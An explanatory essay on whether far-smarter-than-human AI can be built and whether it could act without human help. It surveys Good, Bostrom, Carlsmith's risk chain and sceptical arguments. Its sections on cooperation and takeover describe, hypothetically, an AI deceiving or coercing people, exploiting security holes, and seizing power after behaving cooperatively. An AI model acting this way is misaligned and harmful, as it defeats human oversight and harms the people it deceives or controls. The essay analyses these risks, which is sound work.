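# Could a far-smarter-than-human AI be built, and could it act without human cooperation?

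## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including science, strategy and social skill. No public system fits that description as of December 2026, though several companies are openly trying to build one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists among them both firms that exist for that purpose and established ones such as Meta and Alibaba. A long-running worry is that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would take control of the world from humans. This worry concerns both what the system would want and what it could do. Many people dismiss the danger on the second point alone, because they think even a hostile superintelligence would lack the power to be a threat.

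People who doubt the claim have three main reasons. Some think that nobody can build a far-smarter-than-human AI, or at least not within any period worth planning for. Others argue that an AI could do nothing without human help, because software has no hands and relies on people to run power stations, lay cables and make chips. Still others expect that people would notice what the AI was doing and stop it, however clever it was. People often raise these doubts together, but each rests on different evidence, since the physical limits of computing don't affect how easily a forged email fools a security guard.

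### Ultraintelligent machines and superintelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), gave the definition on which most later ones are based: a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in AI ability that occurs because AI improves AI. He wanted this to happen, and opened the paper by saying that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people ever need make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he conceded that he was uncertain whether it would benefit or harm the world overall.

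The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a slightly weaker definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom describes three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. It does best on work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, able to do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

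An argument against one form of far-smarter-than-human AI may not apply to the others. If no mind could ever be much deeper than the deepest human one, the quality form would be impossible, but a million copies of a first-rate scientist might still work together at high speed. Because more copies and more speed could be enough, the step to such an AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does nearly all cognitive work about as well as humans do, may be shorter than it sounds. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. Speed has its own limit, however, because the outside world does not speed up with the thinker, so experiments and construction would seem very slow to a very fast mind.

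Amadori and colleagues note that some experts set an even higher bar, using "superintelligence" only for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. People who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible should first check that they mean the same thing by it.

### Four kinds of cooperation

For the second doubt, human cooperation means any human action that a system relies on. People can cooperate in four ways, and saying that an AI "needs people" means something different for each.

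People may help an AI knowingly and willingly, as when an engineer understands what the system is trying to do and assists it anyway. People who find the danger absurd are probably picturing this kind of help, since few would knowingly help a machine overpower everyone else. If an AI needed such help from many people, ordinary refusal would be enough to stop it.

Paid help requires much less of the helper. A contractor who replaces a failed disk knows the task and the fee and has no particular reason to ask what the work is for. The AI needs money and a way to contact the contractor. To withhold such work, people would first have to learn that something was wrong, and then each of them would have to turn down the income.

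With deceived help, a person acts on a false belief and would refuse if she knew the truth. For example, a manager approves a purchase because the AI misled her about what the equipment is for. Safety then depends on someone detecting the deception before the work is done.

Forced help comes from people who know what is going on and object to it, but comply because refusing would be worse for them. Their knowledge does not protect them, but an AI can coerce them only if it has something to threaten them with. Coercion is therefore an unlikely first step for a system that does not yet have that leverage.

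The kinds overlap in practice (a contractor may be both paid and misled), but the distinction matters because an AI could depend on people who never agreed to help it. The staff of a power station work for wages and do not vet what customers do with the electricity, so a hostile AI could depend on them completely for years.

### Extinction, takeover and gradual loss of control

How much independence an AI would need also depends on the outcome, and extinction is the most demanding case. Computers need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, and an AI that killed everyone while people still supplied these things would not run for long afterwards. To outlast humanity, it would have to be what the analyst Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that control enough machinery to keep running and multiplying if every human died. But depending on people gives an AI a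 reason to hold back only if it plans ahead and its plans require it to keep running. An AI that did not value its own survival, or that misjudged how long its supplies would last, could still cause extinction and then stop running.

Takeover is a broader category, in which AI systems gain lasting control over what happens to humanity, against its will. It doesn't require machines that can manage without people, because billions of people could survive a takeover and keep working, and the AI could rely on their work indefinitely.

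Gradual loss of control does not either. Amadori and colleagues describe a range of ways in which experts expect humanity to lose control. These range from a single system that behaves cooperatively and then suddenly seizes power to people gradually ceding control as AI systems replace them across economic, political and social life. In the gradual case, the AI may never have to deceive anyone, and people cooperate knowingly and willingly for most of the process because each handover is convenient. It becomes a takeover if people come to want control back and cannot get it. The argument that an AI would need human labour therefore counts against one kind of extinction, but much less against the other two outcomes.

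### The argument as a chain

For humanity to lose control in any of these ways, several things must all be true. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
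|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems with advanced abilities, planning and strategic awareness becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
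| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. These are one person's judgements, and Carlsmith calls them unstable. Using low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, so the breakdown into premises is more useful than the final probability.

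The first premise requires less than superintelligence. The systems need only beat the best humans at some set of tasks that brings real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. The premise could therefore be true even if no machine could surpass people at nearly everything. Doubts about whether AI could act without people or outwit them bear on the fifth premise, which concerns disempowerment and can be true while everyone is still alive and working. The third and fourth are largely about what AI systems would be disposed to do. If we grant the first four premises, Carlsmith's own probabilities for the remaining two give 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%.

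Invented numbers make the mechanics easier to see. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that somebody can build a superintelligence, a 0.5 chance that it can act without people and a 0.5 chance that it can outwit them. If the danger requires all three, its probability is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225.

If any of these numbers is zero, the product is zero and the argument fails. A low number only makes the product smaller. Someone who is 90% sure that people would see through the machine sets the last number at 0.1, which makes the product 0.045. That is low, but not negligible for an event of this size.

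Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier links hold, but people tend to judge each link on its own. These links share a cause, which is how much extra intelligence helps in practice. The more it helps, the more likely an AI is to succeed both at designing machines to replace its human workers and at deceiving its overseers. Suppose the chance of outwitting people is 0.8 if the AI can act without them and 0.2 if it cannot. The average over the two cases is still 0.5, but the chain now gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The dependence could also run the other way. An AI that was visibly building its own factories might put everyone on guard, and if that cut its chance of outwitting people to 0.2, the product would fall to 0.09.

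Carlsmith warns of three difficulties. The first is that it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. The second is that the final probability can depend on how many steps the argument is divided into. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so they may give each step a probability of 0.9. Multiplying these gives 0.53 for six steps and 0.35 for ten, although nothing in the world has changed. Merging steps can cause the opposite error, because it can hide how many conditions must hold. The third is that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, because it could come about in other ways, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound.

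The middle link in the invented chain is not strictly necessary for a takeover, because the AI could get physical work done either by machines or by people whom it pays, deceives or forces. If the machine route would succeed with probability 0.3 and the human route with probability 0.4, independently of each other, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.58. Using 0.58 for the middle link raises the product from 0.225 to 0.261. Correlation now lowers the estimate instead of raising it, because if the two routes tend to succeed or fail together, 0.58 drops towards 0.4, the probability of the likelier route. Whether the simple product is too high or too low therefore depends on which links are necessary and on what they have in common.

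### Who holds which doubt

The best available overview of these opinions is *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, December 2025). The paper uses language models to identify the premises and conclusions in what guests said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many AI researchers and executives. The September 2026 revision covers episodes up to number 493, from March 2026, and finds 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

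Some of the categories Truong and colleagues used for the optimists' arguments roughly match the three doubts. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. This is mostly a claim about timing, which is weaker than claiming that superintelligence cannot be built and easier for events to disprove. Four relied on human oversight and safeguards, such as the power to switch a system off. Only one argued that AI could not cause extinction because it would still depend on human infrastructure. The speakers were podcast guests, not a sample of the public, so the last figure does not show how common that argument is elsewhere.

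Individual speakers' views do not always fit a single category. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with time to add guardrails at each stage and with well-behaved AIs to use against any that go rogue. He mainly doubts that a machine could outwit everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the whole argument as untestable and self-contradictory. On the other side, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a clever enough system would rather exploit security holes than ask people to copy it, since asking is slow and might alert them. Amadori and colleagues add a further group, who can accept AGI but reject the rest of the argument, because they expect AI to take over much or even nearly all human work while denying that it will bring radically new powers.

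Differences in values account for little of this disagreement. Truong and colleagues traced each clash between an optimist and a pessimist to the underlying disagreements that led to the others. About two thirds of these underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and 11% concerned what is good or bad. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks a superintelligence can't be controlled permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone would get a second chance after a failure.

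## Whether intelligence far above the human level is possible at all

Somebody can build a superintelligence only if such a thing can exist, which is a separate question from whether today's methods will produce one. Human brains show that matter can think at the human level. Anyone who believes superintelligence is impossible therefore has to name something that permits human intelligence but blocks anything far beyond it, or something that stops computers from doing what brains do. Several well-known impossibility arguments fail because they would also rule out human intelligence.

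### No known ceiling at the human level

In a 2014 article for *The Independent*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued that no physical law prevents particles from computing in more advanced ways than the particles in human brains do. This shows only that nobody knows of a barrier, and physicists could still discover one, but it would be a strange coincidence if it lay exactly at the human level. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and it worked under constraints that have little to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult brain has to run on about 20 watts. Bostrom adds that humans started a technological civilisation because they were the first species able to, which gives no reason to think they are the best possible species for the job.

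Bostrom also compares the brain's parts with electronic ones. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels 2.5 million times faster.

Signal speed limits how large a brain can be if its parts are to work closely together. Suppose any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, or five each way. At 120 metres a second, a nerve signal covers 0.6 metres in five milliseconds, so the brain can be at most 0.6 metres across. Light covers 1,500 kilometres in the same time, so a computer with optical connections could fill many very large buildings and still easily meet the condition.

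These ratios overstate the computer's advantage. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons all work at once, whereas a processor needs many cycles to simulate a single neuron. The ratios are evidence that biological parts fall far short of what physics allows, not that a computer could think ten million times faster than a person.

The advantages of software may matter more than those of hardware. Engineers can copy a trained AI system in minutes, run thousands of copies at once, and edit one to see whether it does better. A human expert takes more than two decades to raise and educate, and nobody can copy her knowledge into another brain. Many fast copies of one first-rate scientist might be enough to far exceed human intelligence, so an argument that this is impossible has to show either that computers can't reach the human level or that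 greater numbers, speed and depth of thought would add very little.

### The energy cost of computation

Physics does set some limits on computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

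1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses about 20 joules a second. If a device spent all of that power on erasing bits at Landauer's limit, it could make

20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

The brain appears to erase far fewer bits a second than Landauer's limit allows for the power it uses. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to do the brain's tasks, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. One operation may erase many bits, but even at 100 bits per operation, 10¹⁵ operations a second would mean 10¹⁷ erasures a second, one 70,000th of what the limit allows.

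Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain depend on how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), put the requirement at about 10¹⁸ operations a second for a model of neurons that fire and connect, and about 10²² for one that also reproduces the electrical activity inside each cell. The larger figure exceeds the number of bit erasures per second that the brain's power supply could support. Imitating a brain in such fine detail can take much more computation than doing what the brain does.

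A computer also isn't limited to the brain's 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, which makes it about 35 times less efficient than a brain by Carlsmith's central estimate. But one gigawatt, the scale of the largest data centres, would power over a million such chips.

How a system organises its computation matters at least as much as the amount. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain, a single H100 has had that capacity since 2022, but it needs the right software to do anything intelligent, a condition Carlsmith attaches to the estimate. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but most were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The physical limits leave ample room above the human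 level, and the serious impossibility arguments are about whether any software could use that room.

### Modelling a complex system

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025) that, for mathematical reasons, no software could equal human intelligence, let alone far exceed it. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce what those systems do.

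The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate a process that isn't ergodic with a bet devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. After two rounds, $100 becomes $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four outcomes are losses. Over many rounds, a typical gambler's money is multiplied by about √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 each time and shrinks to almost nothing, so the average across gamblers is a poor predictor of what will happen to any one of them.

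A machine learning system learns by reducing its errors on a set of examples. The theory guarantees good performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing.

One objection is that the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is entirely physical, but note that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Using it would also require the equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their starting state, which nobody could measure. Even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events in an unpredictable world.

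That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to copy a brain particle by particle, but the computer scientist William Rapaport, Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, doubts that AI needs such a copy. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he distinguishes between emulating a system, which means reproducing its internal steps, and simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. He thinks most AI researchers need only simulation, and only well enough to fall within the range of human ability. For instance, Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof from self-driving cars, but human drivers have accidents all the time, so a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

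Rapaport also notes that "cannot" in the book could mean either that mathematicians have no method for modelling complex systems today or that no such method is possible. Alan Turing established the second kind of impossibility when he proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They say that the necessary advance would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport points out that their account of complex systems relies on a textbook that describes those systems as algorithmic.

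Peters's bet counts against the argument because it is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model, and they have not proved that anything does. They also predict that AI systems will fail on sequences absent from their training material. That prediction fits poorly with the fact that AI systems proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026.

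Landgrebe and Smith say their argument does not rule out human intelligence, because the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic events without any preparation, which is what they call intelligence. In the philosopher Jonathan Simon's reconstruction, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the argument is that computers cannot adequately model certain complex systems, that people cope with such systems anyway, and that if brains were computers they could cope only by modelling them, so brains are not computers. The weak step is the assumption that a computer needs an adequate model to cope. People get by with rough, partial models of the weather, the economy and each other, and such models may be enough for a computer too. Even if brains do something that computers cannot, engineers might one day build other machines that do it, and the argument gives no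 reason to think those machines would be limited to the human level.

### Hard problems and route planning

Other sceptics accept that computers can think but expect hard problems to stop them from becoming far more intelligent than people. Their argument draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam applies it to designing AI. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes effort proportional to *N*², and that a human team can design a mind as intelligent as itself. An AI twice as intelligent as the team could then design a mind of intelligence √2 ≈ 1.41, only about 70% of its own level. Naam concludes that there would be no runaway growth in intelligence. His calculation casts doubt on such an intelligence explosion, but it starts with an AI twice as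 intelligent as the whole team that built it, so it does not show that AI cannot surpass people.

A broader version of the argument is that most problems worth solving are so hard that even a much better thinker could solve only slightly larger cases than a human can. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which a driver must visit each of a number of cities once and return home by the shortest route. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible round trips. With 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. With 30 cities it would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

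A cleverer method, known since 1962, avoids checking every route and takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. On the same computer, it would take about 16 minutes for 30 cities but about 4 × 10¹⁷ years for 100. Nobody has found a method that guarantees the shortest route for every map in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

That guarantee covers the worst case, meaning the most awkward map anyone could devise. On the maps delivery companies typically face, nearby cities form clusters, and a program can discard huge numbers of routes at once by proving that none of them could beat the best route found so far. The writer Gwern Branwen notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that programs have found the exact shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities. Most of the difficulty disappears if the driver accepts a route that is a fraction of a percent too long.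 By 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

An agent can get around many other problems in the same ways, by accepting an approximate answer, using a method that works on most cases, or changing the problem. A warehouse owner, for example, can paint lines on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings. Naam used protein folding as an example of a hard problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins accurately without solving the general problem that theorists proved hard.

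The argument from computational complexity is still partly right. If the work doubles with every extra unit of problem size, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more units, and one a million times faster only twenty. This is roughly true of some tasks, including breaking well-designed codes by trying every key, and a superintelligence without a better method would face the same limit. But if the work grows only with the square of the size, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times larger. Complexity classes also don't account for differences in hardware and programming, which can make one solver vastly faster than another at the same problem.

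Human brains face the same hard problems as computers, with less memory and slower parts than computers have. If computational complexity prevented useful intelligence, people could not plan journeys, design medicines or play chess, so complexity theory cannot show that the limit lies at the human level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution, not a fast way to solve every hard problem.

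### A proof about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so an algorithm for it exists, but they claim to prove that nobody could find such an algorithm by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

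They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution of situations and the ways in which humans behave in them. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her program doesn't have to be very human-like either. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, the program *A* must satisfy

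Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* measures how much information a situation contains and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as *n* grows. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do noticeably better than that. She needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that pair a string of zeros and ones with a single digit, and is promised that either some small, fast program predicts the digit correctly every time, or no program of that size does appreciably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that the time required grows unmanageably fast as the strings get longer. His result,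 like most of its kind, relies on widely believed but unproven assumptions. A fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve the puzzle quickly, because one could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. Whether the program beat chance would show which case held. Since no fast solution to the puzzle exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists either. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a decoy that gets human behaviour wrong in exponentially many situations.

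The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy describes a gap in the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The task is to learn from a distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that can learn from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. Human behaviour is much more orderly than such a distribution has to be. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have edges, surfaces and repeated patterns. The proof also covers distributions generated with a cryptographic hash function so that nobody could learn them. Showing that no method can learn all of these distributions leaves open whether some method can learn human behaviour.

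To show that the proof rules out too much, Guerzhoy replaces the human behaviour in it with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, but the proof then implies that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs, which they have done successfully since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. An inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others, makes such tasks learnable, and image-recognition networks have one that suits photographs. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no bias could suit it. Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. He claims only that nobody has proved that machine learning cannot reach the human level, and does not claim to have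 shown that it will.

If the theorem applied to every learner, children's learning would be hard to explain. A child learns to talk and behave like the people around her from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia could have, and the natural explanation is that evolution gave her helpful biases. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) extends the point to evolution, arguing that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either a basic assumption of complexity theory is false or their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. Van Rooij and colleagues do not say that human minds are impossible, but their argument needs some reason why engineers could not produce what evolution did.

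Even a correct version of the theorem would apply to how humanlike an AI is, not how capable it is. Chess programs win with moves that no human would choose. A superintelligence could likewise behave very differently from people and still be better than them at science or strategy.

### No free lunch

Sceptics often cite David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems as an argument against general intelligence. The theorems imply that, across all possible problems, a method that does better than average on some must do worse than average on others.

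Suppose someone sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. Every prediction rule is right for four of the eight possible sequences. "Repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite rule is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule beats any other. But if 000 and 111 occur more often than the rest, repeating the last digit works better than the opposite rule.

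The neuroscientist Erik Hoel builds a wider principle on this in a 2017 essay, later revised for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He concedes that the theorems cover all possible problems, including ones that never arise, but argues that improving a mind for some tasks will handicap it for others, as happens with living things. No organism could tolerate heat like the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive like a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, Hoel argues, no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination. He thinks specialists would always beat a generalist at its weaker tasks.

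If the theorems ruled out general competence, they would also rule out human intelligence, since a human does no better than a lizard when averaged over all possible problems. Yet humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems that actually come up, as a reader of Hoel's essay objected. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, responds to an AI researcher who had also invoked the theorems. It points out that the real world has structure. Human brains outperform those of other primates in many places that natural selection never prepared them for, including the Moon, because learning from past experience works there too. They would fail in a universe where the future bore no simple relation to the past, but no AI will have to compete with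 people in such a universe.

Hoel's broader principle is more plausible, because trade-offs are real. But they prevent a mind from improving at everything at once only if it has already made every improvement that wouldn't make it worse at something else, and there is no evidence that human brains have done so. Many of the brain's trade-offs come from biology. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both Hoel and Kevin Kelly, mainly argues that constraints on evolved brains need not apply to intelligence in general. A brain has a fixed volume and a small energy supply, so a larger region for one task leaves less for another. A computer system can add hardware, or keep a separate specialist program for each task and switch between them. An AI that ran the best Go program and the best factoring program would be almost as good at each task as the specialist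 programs alone.

In an update to the essay, Hoel acknowledges that single AI systems can now do well at many tasks, and he now expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he defines it as something that would see humans as children at best and ants at worst, so his remaining disagreement is largely about how far a machine could surpass people.

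### Intelligence without a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in his 2017 blog post *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "above" is the wrong word, because intelligence consists of many different abilities and doesn't rise along a single scale from mice through humans to machines. No human could remember the locations of several thousand acorns, as a squirrel can, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly expects future AIs to be strange, each better than people at some things and worse at others. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and call superintelligence an incoherent concept.

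Kelly is right that no single number captures everything a mind can do, and drawing intelligence as a line on a chart invites confusion. But one mind can exceed another without a common scale. A mind that is better at every ability on a list is better overall, however the abilities are weighted. Bostrom's definition takes this form, since it requires greater performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some abilities also bring more power than others. For example, people control whether a forest is cut down, even though squirrels are better at remembering acorns.

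Researchers have also proposed single scales. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined one in 2007 that adds up an agent's performance over all computable problems:

intelligence = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*,

where *V* is how well the agent does on a problem and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A problem with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Because simple problems count for more, the measure escapes the no-free-lunch theorems, which weight all problems equally. It has serious drawbacks, since nobody can calculate *K* in general, and Hoel points out that humans would score poorly on it because most possible problems are unlike anything people are good at. Still, it shows that a general scale of intelligence is at least definable.

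Kelly also argues that the material a mind is made of matters. All general-purpose computers can in theory run the same programs, but only with unlimited memory and time. Kelly infers that only something very like human tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed. He may be right, but a silicon mind could think very differently from people and still be formidable, and Kelly himself expects AIs to solve problems that people cannot.

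Kelly also applies his claim that no mind is fully general to people, whose minds he regards as a specialised bundle of abilities that evolved for survival on Earth. His argument is therefore consistent with human intelligence, but this makes it less reassuring. Humans spread across the planet and drove many other species to extinction with what he considers a specialised mind, so an AI might not need a fully general one either.

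Kelly's most direct challenge is to ask why humans could not already be at the maximum. He argues that every known physical quantity is finite, so intelligence probably has a limit too, and that limit could be close to the human level. It is reasonable to conclude that a limit exists, but the argument does not establish where it is. Hoel's reader compares intelligence with speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, but machines well below that limit can still be extremely fast by human standards. In several of the abilities Kelly lists, such as memory and arithmetic, machines passed the human maximum decades ago. For others, such as judging what a rival will do next, nobody knows how much improvement is possible, and the limit may come from the information available rather than from the mind that uses it.

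## Whether present AI research can reach it

Nothing known rules out a superintelligence, but today's methods could stall before producing one. AI companies hope to prevent that by handing more of their research to AI systems. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI took over those decisions too, it could set off the intelligence explosion that Good predicted in 1965, but progress could also slow down.

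### Good's argument as a growth model

Good's argument that each machine could design a better one gives a reason to expect continued improvement, but not to expect that it will be fast or go far. For example, if the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better still, and the gains keep halving, then improvement never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

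Modern versions of the argument therefore start from the returns to research. Let *C* be all the research effort spent on AI software so far, and let *A* be the ability of the resulting AI, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose each doubling of *C* produces *r* doublings of *A*. In suitable units,

*A* = *C*ʳ.

To double *A*, researchers must multiply *C* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research, the work also goes twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

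2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |

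Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase. With *r* = 1.5, even an endless series of doublings would take less than five years in total, so the model predicts infinite ability by a definite date. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall. The dispute is over how much ability would grow before it did. A thousandfold increase in *A* could also mean a thousand times as many copies of the same AI researcher, which would be closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a single mind a thousand times cleverer.

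Nobody knows whether *r* is above 1. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research on algorithms allow a value below 1 but give a good chance of a higher one. The article also reports a March 2025 forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought. Accounting for both the feedback loop and the limits that would end it, Davidson thought AI would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. In recent years, better algorithms have each year more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. At that rate, three years of progress in one would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, and each would be more capable than before.

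A shortage of chips could stop the acceleration even if *r* is high, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose doubling *A* speeds up research only by a factor of 2ᵃ, where *a* is less than 1, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − *a*) times as long as the last. With *r* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.5, that is 2^(0.17), or about 1.12, so progress slows down. 80,000 Hours describes a second feedback loop in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. That loop would take years because it also depends on factories and power supplies.

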